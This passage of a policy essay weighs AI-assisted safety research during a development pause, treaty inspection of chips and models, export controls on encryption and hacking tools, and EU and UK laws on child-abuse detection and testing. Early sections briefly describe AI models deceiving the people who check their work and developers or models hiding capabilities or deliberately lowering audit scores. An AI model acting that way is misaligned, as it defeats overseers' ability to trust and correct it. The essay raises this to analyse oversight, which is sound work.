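AI that triples the pace of the work halves the total risk, but AI that speeds it up by only a fifth increases the risk. The break-even speed-up is 1.34 times, whether the work would take 5 years or 50. That is roughly the ratio of the yearly risk with the AI to the yearly risk without it, 4% to 3%. If the AI doubled the yearly risk to 6%, it would have to roughly double the pace to be worth using.

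The benefit depends on the usable speed-up for the whole programme. If AI does a fifth of the work ten times as fast and people do the rest at the old pace, the whole programme goes only 1.22 times as fast, which is too little. If AI can do half the work at that speed, the programme goes 1.82 times as fast and the total risk falls to 20%. Time spent checking the AI's results reduces these speed-ups.

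Misleading results matter more than slow ones. Suppose AI triples the pace of safety research but also adds a chance that researchers accept a solution that doesn't work. The advantage disappears once that chance exceeds about 15%. A developer who wants to justify using AI this way therefore needs some evidence of how often its reviewers miss such errors.

The constant yearly risk is the least realistic part of the example. Algorithms improve, and people may hide more chips, so a cap would probably weaken over time. If the risk without AI started at 1% and rose by one percentage point each year, 10 years of work would carry a total risk of 43%. Using AI that adds one percentage point to each year's risk and makes the work only 1.2 times as fast would lower the total slightly, to 39%, because the time saved comes at the end, when the risk is highest.

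### When to pause

Scher and colleagues want AI development to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system. Once such a system exists, they point out, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would take more invasive inspection. More chips would also spread around the world during the wait. Nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous capability, so a government that plans to stop at the last safe moment may stop too late.

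An early pause leaves safety researchers with weaker AI. In the example above, pausing when AI makes their work only 1.2 times as fast could be worse than pausing later, when it makes their work three times as fast. But a more capable AI is also better at deceiving the people who check its work, so the usable speed-up may not grow with capability. Nobody has measured that relationship well enough to use it to choose a date for a pause.

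Delay has other drawbacks. In a 2026 analysis that Carlsmith discusses, Bostrom considers only people alive today and assumes that safe superintelligence would greatly extend their lives. He concludes that a slowdown should last a few years at most and should come once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe. Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, a further year of delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks delay could easily lower the risk by that much each year for a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

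The developers and their critics disagree about how much to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants to slow the growth of capabilities enough for risk prevention to keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still considers stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up safety research. America's lead over China is much shorter than that. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, as a signal to China, and try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

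An early pause by one country could do the most harm to oversight. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. After that, American auditors limited to paused models would face foreign systems more capable than their own tools.

### Whether inspectors need advanced AI

The main checks in MIRI's treaty are physical. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips by tracing the supply chain, requiring owners to report them, watching power consumption, making surprise visits and listening to whistleblowers. Inspectors would then have continuing access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could report how people use the chips. None of this needs a frontier model, though an older one could help match sales records or sort satellite photographs.

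These methods work best against large projects. If an H100 does about 10^15 useful operations a second, an unmonitored group of 16 would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, but only a week to reach 10^22. About 390 of the chips could reach 10^24 in a month. They would draw roughly 270 kilowatts, around a thousandth of what a very large AI data centre uses. Power monitoring alone could easily miss them, so inspectors would depend on chip counts and informants.

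Hidden progress in algorithms makes enforcing a pause harder. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects progress to slow if a pause cuts off researchers and chips, but automated AI research could speed it up again. Catching such a project would require monitoring people as well as machines. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Their approach would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Carlsmith worries that the surveillance needed for high confidence would be frightening.

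Other parts of inspection call for AI. Inspectors who approve a medium-sized training run under the treaty must check that it uses only permitted methods, which means reading a lot of code. People could do this for a few runs, and an older model could help with more. Checking a perplexity limit takes less work, since an inspector with access to the model can run it on secret text and calculate the loss. It is much harder to tell whether the developer made the score worse on purpose.

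Forethought's plan would need the most capable inspectors. It suggests regular capability audits during training, and perhaps supervisors from the international project working inside each company. Inspectors would have to find out whether a model could automate AI research, even if its developer or the model had a reason to hide it. Narrower restrictions leave more protective AI available, but inspectors depend on that AI much more than if they only had to count chips.

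Approving the next step after a pause is another difficulty. Carlsmith expects a domestic regulator to manage it, because a company can show officials its secrets without showing its competitors. An international body, however, would employ people from rival countries. If the United States gave it evidence that a new model was safe, American officials would assume that the methods would leak to China and help any secret project there. Carlsmith suggests that AI might help with such evaluations. An AI inspector could, for example, read the confidential material and report only whether the model had met the standard. Both countries would first have to trust the inspector, and would probably find it easier to trust an older model that each had studied for years than either side's newest.

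## Export controls on encryption and on hacking tools

Nobody has yet tried an international cap on AI, but governments have used export controls on software that attackers and defenders both need. In the 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. In 2013, the 41 states that coordinated their controls on arms and dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement added a class of hacking tools to its control list.

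### Why exported encryption had short keys

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects a customer's card number from thieves, but can also hide the messages of a hostile army or terrorist group. Intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign traffic, while American companies wanted to sell software abroad. US controls on encryption balanced foreign policy against trade for much of the 20th century, according to *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019).

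Short keys were a compromise, since a company could export a product if its encryption was weak enough. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, and the simplest attack is to try them all. A hypothetical machine that tests a billion keys a second would need this long:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2.3 years |
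| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 585 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10^22 years |

Exported web software typically used 40-bit keys, but the limit was looser by the late 1990s. According to a researcher's blog post, *Adding exploits to Wassenaar was a mistake if you care about security*, the Wassenaar Arrangement then restricted mass-market encryption only above 64 bits. An agency with a thousand machines, each testing about a billion keys per second, could try every 64-bit key in seven months, while a thief with one such machine would need almost six centuries. A limit on key length can therefore, for a while, let agencies break encryption that most criminals can't.

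Weak export keys can't stay breakable by only one government for long, because computers get cheaper. If the price of computation halves every two years, an attack that cost $100,000 in 1995 would cost about $100 in 2015, even if nobody found a better method. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) write in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that one kind of export key was meant to be "tractable only to NSA". Two decades of better hardware and algorithms let many others break such keys.

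Meanwhile, people with something to hide could get strong encryption elsewhere. PGP, a free program for encrypting email, had spread over the internet. The FBI investigated its creator, Phil Zimmermann, from 1993 to 1996 for exporting munitions without a licence, but the copies were already in circulation. The limits weakened encryption for ordinary customers who used whatever came with their browser.

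### How the weak mode outlived the rule

A website in the 1990s had to serve either kind of browser, so the protocols that set up encrypted web connections, SSL and its successor TLS, included both strong and weak modes. When a browser connects, it lists the modes it supports, and the server picks one. The slides for *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* list eight export modes in TLS, all with 40-bit keys.

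The export rules also restricted the much larger numbers that a browser and server use to agree on a key. DigiCert's *FREAK* puts the limit for RSA, the most common method, at 512 bits. Attackers break these numbers mathematically, without trying every value, so a 512-bit number is much weaker than its length suggests.

In 2000, the European Union abolished encryption export controls between its members, and the Clinton administration then relaxed US controls on exports to the EU and several other countries. Browsers could use stronger encryption by then, but many administrators left the weak modes enabled on their servers to avoid losing the few visitors with old browsers. This seemed harmless because modern browsers never requested those modes.

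In March 2015, researchers disclosed FREAK, a flaw that let attackers exploit the export-grade encryption some servers still supported. An attacker positioned between a browser and a server could alter the browser's opening message to make it request export-grade encryption, and the server would reply with a 512-bit key. The browser should have rejected this key, but CERT Coordination Center's *SSL/TLS implementations accept export-grade RSA keys (FREAK attack)* (2015) explains that some software accepted export keys it had not requested. The attacker could then factor the key and read the traffic.

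Researchers did this to the NSA's website for about $100, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015). They could insert content into the site but gained no access to the agency's internal network. Servers usually kept the same weak key until someone restarted them, so an attacker who factored it once could use it against many visitors.

Logjam, which researchers also published in 2015, exploited a different way of agreeing on a key, called Diffie-Hellman. A prime number p and a base g are public. The browser chooses a secret number a and sends the remainder when g^a is divided by p. The server does the same with its own secret number b. Each can then calculate the shared secret:

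g^(ab) mod p

An eavesdropper would have to work out a or b first, which is extremely hard if p is large enough. In the export modes, p had at most 512 bits. Most of the attacker's work depends only on p, and about 92% of the vulnerable sites used one of two primes. Adrian and colleagues spent a week of computing on each of those primes and could then break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. The browser could not detect the switch to the weak mode, because the server's signature covered its numbers but not the name of the mode.

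The two teams scanned the internet to see how many servers still accepted the weak modes:

| Flaw | HTTPS sites among the million most popular domains | All HTTPS servers with browser-trusted certificates |
|---|---|---|
| FREAK | 9.6% | 36.7% |
| Logjam | 8.4% | 3.4% |

The FREAK figures come from Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), who tracked the flaw from the day it became public. The figures somewhat overstate the danger, because the attack worked only if the browser also had the bug. Safari, Internet Explorer and Chrome on Android had it, but Firefox and Chrome for Windows did not. A week after the announcement, the exposed sites still included those of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission, so a rule that applied only to exports had left Americans exposed too.

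These scans measured exposure, and no one knows how many attackers exploited it. The benefit to intelligence agencies is just as hard to measure, because they have said little publicly about what the short keys let them read. That benefit was probably substantial in the 1990s, when American companies made much of the world's software.

By the 2010s, the NSA may not have needed weakened keys. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe how it decrypted traffic from virtual private networks, which companies use to connect their offices securely. Adrian and colleagues suspect that the agency was breaking 1024-bit Diffie-Hellman, which is twice the export limit. They estimate that special hardware costing about $13 million could do the main calculation for one widely shared 1024-bit prime each year. That is small compared with the 2012 budget of the agency's wider programme, which was $10.5 billion.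 However, the evidence is indirect, and the agency might have used another method.

### Spyware and the 2013 controls

The Wassenaar controls on hacking tools were a response to abuses. Carnegie Endowment (2016) describes how the Ethiopian government spied on a citizen in Maryland with software from Gamma International, a British-German company. Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab discovered the spying. Existing export rules did not cover some of the technology involved. Critics had accused France and Britain of letting their companies equip authoritarian governments. Each country proposed a new control, and Wassenaar members adopted both in December 2013.

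One control covered equipment for monitoring internet traffic. It applied only to systems that could work on a national-scale network and performed every function on a list, including extracting message content and mapping a person's contacts. Ruohonen and Kimppa consider its scope relatively narrow.

The other control concerned "intrusion software", defined as software "specially designed or modified to avoid detection" by monitoring products, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's "protective countermeasures". The software must also extract or change data, or alter "the standard execution path of a program" so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

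The members controlled the products used to create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology (which in export law includes technical knowledge) for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014) suggests that the drafters chose this structure so that researchers could still exchange samples of malicious code. Privacy International, which campaigns against surveillance, argued in *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* for wording broad enough to cover variants of spyware but precise enough to spare other products.

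### Why the definition covered ordinary tools

Bratus and colleagues argue that the definition described common programming techniques rather than spying. For example, an engineer can repair a flaw in a server that must run day and night by changing the running program in the computer's memory. Modern systems place code at unpredictable addresses to make it harder for attackers to find, so the repair software has to scan the memory to locate the faulty code. It then diverts the program to the corrected instructions.

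The repair arguably meets both parts of the definition, since it bypasses a protective countermeasure and makes the program follow outside instructions. A product that automated such repairs across a company's servers could count as a controlled tool for operating intrusion software. An exporter could reply that nobody had "specially designed" it to defeat countermeasures, but would have to persuade a licensing official or a judge.

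Microsoft's Detours library raised the same problem. It intercepts function calls in Windows programs, and both software developers and malware authors use it, the developers to fix, monitor and debug software. BlackICE, an early personal firewall, installed itself by altering how Windows normally ran.

The definition excluded debuggers, which programmers use to find faults. But in an earlier version of the article, Bratus, Locasto and Shubina (2014) pointed out that a debugger is built from smaller parts. The part that interrupts another program might not count as a debugger on its own, although engineers often improve debuggers by working on such parts.

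The controls on tools for creating intrusion software also threatened research on automatic exploit generation, an early version of what Mythos Preview does now. Developers can use the generated exploits to tell which flaws are dangerous enough to fix first.

The definition was also too narrow in places. Ruohonen and Kimppa note that an attacker can exploit many flaws, such as errors in a program's own logic, without making the program run instructions supplied from outside. The control might therefore have missed some of an attacker's tools even though it covered an engineer's repair tool.

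Another oddity was that an exemption for publicly available software favoured the riskier way of disclosing a flaw. A researcher needed no licence to post an exploit on the internet, where attackers could also get it, but might need one to send it privately to a foreign software company so that the company could fix the flaw.

Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration" software instead, which secretly sends out data without permission from the data's creator or the person who runs the computer. This definition is closer to what makes spyware objectionable, and would have spared nearly all the tools in their examples. But permission depends on the situation rather than the code. A jealous partner could use a program for remotely managing employees' laptops as spyware. The proposal would also have left companies that sell exploits but not spying software largely uncontrolled.

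### The US draft rule of May 2015

Wassenaar decisions take effect in a member country only when it writes them into its own rules. The United States published its draft on 20 May 2015, eleven weeks after FREAK became public. The draft, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), proposed requiring a licence to export the new items to any country except Canada. It explicitly included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers" and products for penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own network.

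The bureau planned to review some exports favourably, including those to many US companies' foreign subsidiaries and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It would judge most others case by case, partly on human rights grounds, which addressed the original concern about spyware. But it would normally refuse a licence for anything with "zero-day" capabilities, meaning it could exploit a flaw the software's maker did not know about. Read literally, the draft would have made it hardest for researchers to tell a foreign company about flaws it did not know about in its own software, which was the information the company most needed.

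The bureau admitted it did not know what impact the rule would have. It asked whether the draft would harm legitimate research, audits and testing, and how many licences companies would need for their own foreign employees. It received almost 300 comments. Many commenters said that the text covered more than its drafters intended and placed a heavy licensing burden on legitimate security work, and that its control on the technology for developing intrusion software could "cripple" research.

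Google called the draft dangerously broad, and security companies including FireEye and Synack formed a coalition against it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that had also fought the encryption controls, objected to the phrase about proprietary research. The department withdrew the draft in July, about two months after publishing it.

The consultation served its purpose by exposing the problem before the rule took effect in the United States. Ruohonen and Kimppa criticise the earlier process, in which Wassenaar's members agreed on the definition with little public discussion. According to Katie Moussouris, who took part in the later talks as a vulnerability expert, every member except the United States had put the controls into its national rules by 2017.

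### The talks of 2016 and 2017

The flawed definition came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, so rewriting the US draft could not fix it, and critics wanted Washington to renegotiate. EFF says in *Now Can We Please Just Stop Trying to Ban Software?* that it lobbied the Commerce and Homeland Security departments to seek complete removal of the intrusion software controls, though it considered this unrealistic. On 29 February 2016, Representative Jim Langevin told the House that the Obama administration had decided to renegotiate. He said in *Renegotiation of Wassenaar Arrangement Intrusion Software Controls* (2016) that the controls "could have been hugely detrimental to our national security".

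The first attempt mostly failed. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement* explains that any change needed the agreement of all 41 members, and they did not accept the main US requests at their meeting in Vienna that December. Threatpost reported that they did agree to refer more specifically to "command and control" systems, which attackers use to direct malicious software on other people's machines. Fox Business' *US fails to renegotiate arms control rule for hacking tools* noted that the incoming Trump administration would have to decide whether to try again.

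It did, and in December 2017 the members published a revised text that excluded technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure covers reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. Cyber incident response covers exchanging information needed to deal with an attack. The members also excluded products that only provide basic software updates, and adopted the narrower wording about command and control.

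These exemptions depend on why people share the knowledge. People can send an exploit abroad without a licence if the recipient will help fix the flaw, but they may still need one if the buyer wants to break into a phone. According to CyberScoop, policymakers, companies and researchers broadly welcomed the result.

### The US licence exception

The US government took almost four more years to add the revised controls to its own rules. It published an interim rule in October 2021 with a new licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). It then delayed the start date from January to 7 March 2022, according to Mohawk Global's *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March* (2022). It issued a final version in May 2022 after more public comments, according to KPMG's *U.S. final rule, information security controls of cybersecurity items* (2022).

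The notice in the Federal Register (2021) sets out who can receive what. These examples show roughly how it treats an American security company:

| Export | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Penetration-testing tool to a bank in France | Allowed under ACE |
| The same tool to a private company in China | Licence, with exceptions for favoured users, vulnerability disclosure and incident response |
| The same tool to a Chinese government agency | Licence |
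| Technical details of a flaw, sent to any of them to get it fixed | Outside these controls |

Whatever the destination, an exporter also cannot use ACE if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the product to interfere with a computer system without the permission of its owner, operator or administrator. Penetration testers have that permission. A spyware company generally could not rely on ACE, even to sell to a friendly country, because a government secretly reading a journalist's phone lacks such permission.

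This condition separates defenders from attackers much better than the 2013 definition because it depends on the purpose of the work as well as the technique. It also shows that the government could keep controlling spyware without requiring a licence for most defensive work. However, its reliability is limited by what the exporter knows about the customer, who may lie.

Some defensive work still needs a licence. The exemption for vulnerability disclosure and incident response covers technical knowledge sent to a government, but generally not the tools themselves. Exporters can send tools without a licence to the national teams that respond to computer attacks in a few places, including Israel and Taiwan, but not to similar teams in other countries on the US restricted lists.

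### Harm that happened and harm that critics predicted

The best-documented case involved Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers break into phones. HP's Zero Day Initiative bought the flaws demonstrated at the contest and immediately told the phone makers how to fix them. HP withdrew from the November 2015 event in Japan. Jewel Timpe, who managed HP's threat research, told Threatpost that the contest required licences in real time and that HP had found no quick, easy way to get them.

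HP had reportedly spent more than $1 million on legal fees studying the Wassenaar rules. Timpe would not confirm the figure, but the organiser, Dragos Ruiu, said it was "not a joke". Ruiu planned to hold the contest anyway with a new sponsor, so HP's withdrawal did not necessarily stop researchers from reporting their flaws. Both men said Canada's version of the rules was much clearer than Japan's, and HP still planned to take part in the next contest in Vancouver, which suggests the harm came partly from how Japan applied the rules. *Mobile Pwn2Own 2017 Returns to Tokyo* (Gorenc, 2017) announced that ZDI would hold a contest in Tokyo on 1 and 2 November 2017, a month before the members agreed the exemptions.

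The other well-known case involves Grant Willcox, a student at Northumbria University in England. His dissertation examined ways to bypass EMET, a free Microsoft tool that made flaws in Windows programs harder to exploit. He removed several pages describing exploits, including one that completely bypassed EMET on a fully updated computer. The Register's *Export control laws force student to censor infosec research* (2015) quotes him as saying that he could not share the exploits with researchers outside the UK without a licence, even though some of those researchers knew EMET well and could have given useful feedback.

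The export rules were only part of the reason. The university's ethics board had forbidden Willcox to publish the exploits because someone might use them to attack a company. Threatpost called his work "one of the few publicly reported casualties" of Wassenaar, but reported that publishing the exploits openly would not have broken its rules. It also reported that Willcox thought the university might have made the same decision even if it had understood the rules better. He could still offer the code to British security companies that showed they would use it to improve security.

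Critics predicted much worse effects. In The Hill, Moussouris warned in December 2017 that licensing paperwork could have delayed by days or weeks the response to an attack like WannaCry, a worm that spread worldwide that May. The Swiss-based researcher feared that governments would threaten researchers with prosecution to make them hand over their exploits. In the same post, the researcher predicted that people would struggle to send samples of government spyware abroad for analysis, which would have protected the spyware companies the controls were supposed to restrain.

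These were plausible readings of the law. But most of Wassenaar's members had adopted the 2013 text by the time of WannaCry, and Moussouris described how the response could have been delayed, not an actual delay. Either national authorities applied the controls sensibly, or researchers ignored them, or the harm was hard to see. A researcher who decides not to email a foreign colleague leaves no record, so the documented cases are probably an undercount. Still, they don't support the most alarming predictions.

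### Whether the controls hindered spyware sellers

There is even less evidence on this side. The clearest case is VUPEN, a French company that sold exploits. In November 2014 it announced that it was closing its French operations and moving to Singapore, which is not a Wassenaar member. The controls may not have been the only reason for the move. If they did cause it, they were a real burden on the company, but they also pushed it beyond the reach of French licensing officials.

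Wassenaar was poorly suited to preventing this. China and Israel were not members either, and Carnegie Endowment (2015) points out that members cannot veto one another's exports. A government that wanted its own spyware company to win a contract could approve the sale. Ruiu concluded that Wassenaar "stops the good guys and doesn't do diddly to the bad guys", but he ran a hacking contest, so he was much better placed to observe the first effect than the second.

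The controls gave national officials a legal way to refuse sales that earlier rules had not covered. To find out how much this mattered, a study could count the licences that governments refused and check whether the customers got similar spyware from another company. A refusal would have achieved something if the replacement was worse or took a year to arrive, but little if a company in Singapore supplied the same thing a week later.

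### How long the repairs took

The repairs took anything from two months to about 15 years:

| Problem | Time to repair | Who pressed for it |
|---|---|---|
| US limits on encryption exports | Much of the 1990s | Companies, academics and campaigners |
| Weak modes left on web servers | About 15 years after the limits eased | Security researchers |
| US draft rule on intrusion software | Two months | Almost 300 commenters |
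| Wassenaar's 2013 text | Four years | The US government, after pressure from industry, researchers and Congress |

The Commerce Department could withdraw its draft on its own, just as it could lift its order against Anthropic's models after less than three weeks. But changing the Wassenaar text needed every member's consent, and most members had already adopted the original text, so they had less reason to hurry than the United States.

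The encryption limits lasted for years despite persistent opposition. The computer scientist Daniel Bernstein challenged them in court, in a case Ruohonen and Kimppa see as a turning point. Free software made the limits harder to enforce, and growing demand for secure technology gave companies a strong commercial reason to oppose them. The EU's decision in 2000 then made it harder for the US government to keep restricting its own exporters.

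The weak modes lasted longest because hardly anyone knew they were a problem. Someone visiting a vulnerable website had no sign that an attacker could weaken the connection, whereas HP's lawyers noticed when a rule interfered with the company's contest. Repairs were quick once researchers published FREAK. Durumeric and colleagues found that the share of vulnerable servers with trusted certificates fell from 36.7% to 6.5%. Administrators could switch off the export modes and browser makers could fix the bug without any government's agreement.

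People with less influence had fewer ways to get the problem fixed. HP could pay lawyers, and Google could get the attention of the Commerce Department. Willcox wrote to the British tax authority, which enforced the export rules, but it referred him to another department without clarifying whether he could publish his work.

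## Privacy and child-protection laws that stopped detection and testing

Privacy and child-protection laws, like trade restrictions, can stop protective work. In December 2020, new EU privacy rules led Facebook to switch off software that searched private messages for images of child sexual abuse. In Britain, the laws against such images kept AI developers from testing whether their models could produce them.

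### The EU gap of 2020 and 2021

The EU's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications. On 21 December 2020 another law, the European Electronic Communications Code, extended it from traditional telephone services to online messaging. The directive had no explicit exception for companies that scanned messages for child abuse images, as several had done for years. Legislators had been negotiating one but failed to agree before the end of the year. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects companies' reports of these images and makes them available to police around the world, called the outcome unintended.

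Facebook responded to the law by turning off its automated detection in the EU. Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft, Roblox and Yubo publicly committed to continue detection, according to NCMEC (2022), which also reproduces an industry complaint of "significant ambiguity" in the law. Facebook's decision mattered most because Facebook had been by far the largest source of reports.

NCMEC compared the weeks before and after the change. Reports concerning the EU fell by 46% in the first three weeks, 51% in the first six and 58% in the first 18. They did not fall to zero, since some companies kept scanning messages and the new rules did not cover public posts. The annual totals show a similar break:

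| | 2020 | 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports NCMEC received worldwide | 21,751,085 | 29,397,681 | +35% |
| Reports made available to EU countries | 1,046,350 | 555,831 | −47% |
| EU share of all reports | 4.81% | 1.89% | −61% |

If the EU's share had stayed at 4.81%, its police forces would have received about 1.4 million reports in 2021 instead of 556,000. NCMEC acknowledges that many factors can affect these numbers. Still, EU reports fell by nearly half within three weeks of the legal change, in a year when worldwide reports rose by a third, which is hard to explain without the change.

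EU negotiators agreed on a temporary exemption on 29 April 2021, and it took effect on 2 August, more than seven months after the gap opened. It allowed but did not require companies to scan for abuse images and for grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them. NCMEC's *Briefly* reports that the decline continued through 2021, even after the exemption began. Companies may have needed time to restart their tools under the new conditions, or part of the decline may have had another cause.

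The European Commission had trouble judging what the exemption achieved because companies reported their scanning inconsistently. LinkedIn reported processing 21 million images and 63,000 videos from the EU in 2022, according to EU Monitor. Other companies provided such different kinds of figures that the data were difficult to combine.

### The case against scanning

Nearly all of those 21 million images presumably had nothing to do with abuse. Opponents of the exemption object to companies searching the private messages of people who are not suspected of anything, however well the software works. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament for the Pirate Party, called voluntary scanning "warrantless, error-prone mass surveillance", as Euronews (2025) reported. On this view, the confidentiality rules worked as they should in December 2020, and legislators then weakened them.

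The error rate is disputed too. A spokesperson for the Swiss federal police said the force had received about 9,000 reports in a year and that just under 10% were "criminally relevant". NCMEC thought this figure was so low that its analysts looked at the images and videos in every 2020 report it had made available to the Swiss police. Using a deliberately conservative definition, they estimated that at least 63% of the image-based reports contained graphic abuse material. The rest included images of people whose age was unclear and suspected grooming.

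Both figures could be right, because the Swiss one covers all reports while NCMEC's covers only those based on images. An image can also show abuse without giving the police a case they can pursue under Swiss law. NCMEC asked the Swiss police to clarify and got no answer. Neither figure measures the scanning software's error rate, because both cover only what companies chose to report.

That error rate depends on what the software looks for. Matching a picture against a database of known abuse images is much more reliable than judging whether a new picture shows abuse or a conversation is grooming. As with the safety classifiers that blocked security teams, even a low error rate produces many mistakes when nearly everyone is innocent. If a company scans 21 million images, matching that wrongly flags one in a million produces 21 false alarms, while a classifier for new images that wrongly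 flags one in 1,000 produces 21,000, each of which could lead a stranger to look at a family's private photographs.

A fall in reports also doesn't show whether more or fewer children were abused. Reports count detections, and the same image can be detected many times. NCMEC mentions one German case in which companies had found and removed the images more than 1,900 times. The half a million reports that disappeared in 2021 therefore represent far fewer than half a million children. Abuse and the sharing of images could continue undetected while reports fell. The EU lost information, some of which would have led the police to a child.

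### The lapse of April 2026

The exemption was supposed to last only until the EU passed a permanent law. Legislators could not agree on one, so in 2024 they extended the exemption to 3 April 2026. The Commission then proposed another extension, to April 2028.

On 11 March 2026, the European Parliament voted by 458 to 103 for a narrower exemption that would end in August 2027. Talks with the Council, which represents the member governments, failed. On 26 March, Parliament rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). The companies' exemption expired a week later because of disagreement over how much scanning to allow, although most members of Parliament had been willing to allow some.

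The gap lasted almost four months. On 23 July, the Council gave final approval to a new exemption that runs until 3 April 2028, as the CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026) explains. The Council accepted Parliament's amendments in order to restore the legal basis quickly, including one that excludes messages with end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and recipient can read. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported that apps such as WhatsApp and Signal therefore fall outside the exemption. The Council has reserved the right to take a different position on encryption in the permanent law, which is still under negotiation.

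The EPP Group, the largest political group in the Parliament and a supporter of scanning, claimed that as many as 55,000 reports of child abuse went missing every day during this gap. This number is hard to reconcile with NCMEC's figures. EU countries received fewer than 2,900 reports a day in 2020, before the first gap, and a loss of 55,000 a day would come to 20 million a year, nearly as many as NCMEC received from the whole world that year. The group may have meant a peak day or a different kind of count, but its figure is a poor guide to the average loss. The 58% fall in 2021 is much better evidence of what happens when companies stop scanning.

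### Why British developers could not test their models

British law makes it a crime to create or possess an indecent image of a child, including one made by AI. Testing an image model's safeguards against this material means trying to get the model to produce it, so a tester who gets past the safeguards has made an illegal image.

According to the UK Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* of 12 November 2025, companies were "legally blocked" from this kind of testing or faced significant legal risk. Developers therefore could not tell when safeguards failed or whether a repair had worked. They could still train a model to refuse such requests, but could not lawfully test it by attacking it as an offender would.

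There are good reasons for such a strict law. Offenders often make AI images from pictures of real children, including past victims, so even a test image can harm someone. A general exception for research would let any offender claim to be doing research. The prohibition presumably also deters some people, though how many is unknown.

The law has not deterred everyone. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and has them removed, acted on 426 reports of AI-generated material between January and October 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. Each report is a web page, which can hold one image or many. The number of individual AI images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560, although the number in the most severe category rose. These counts cover only what the charity found, and they don't measure how much of the material came from weak safeguards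 that lawful testing would have exposed.

### The UK testing defence

On 12 November 2025, the UK government announced a solution in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025). It would amend its Crime and Policing Bill, which already contained a power to authorise tests of AI tools built to make abuse images. The amendments widened this power to cover AI models in general, extreme pornography, and intimate images made or shared without consent. They also covered text. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025) says that testers could now check for material such as advice on grooming techniques.

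The bill became law as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April 2026. Section 111 lets the Secretary of State create defences for people authorised to investigate whether someone made or adapted technology to produce prohibited material, or to test whether technology could be used that way, whatever its maker intended. The second purpose would cover testing an ordinary image model.

Testers need authorisation from the government, which has named AI developers and child-protection charities such as the IWF as likely candidates and can also authorise staff in its own departments. The Act allows it to attach conditions to an authorisation, make breaking them a crime punishable by a fine, charge fees to recover its costs, and suspend or withdraw permission. The details are still to come, but ministers promised that a group of experts would help design safeguards to protect sensitive data,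 stop illegal images from leaking and support testers' wellbeing.

Section 111, which came into force on 29 June 2026, lets the Secretary of State write regulations but does not itself make any testing lawful. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations before they take effect, and the government appears not to have made any yet. Until it does, a British developer who runs such a test seems to be in the same legal position as before the announcement.

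The same Act also makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI tool designed to produce abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Offenders train ordinary models on abuse images and sell the results, and the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) explains that these adapted models were not themselves illegal under earlier law. The offence was still not in force in August.

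Without the testing defence, the new offence could make testing even harder, because a tester may have to adapt an open-weight model in the same way as an offender to find out how easily it can be done. The offence has its own defence for people who act to prevent or investigate crime, but they have to prove this after being charged. An authorised tester would have permission beforehand, which is much more useful to a company whose lawyers must approve the work.

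### The position in the United States

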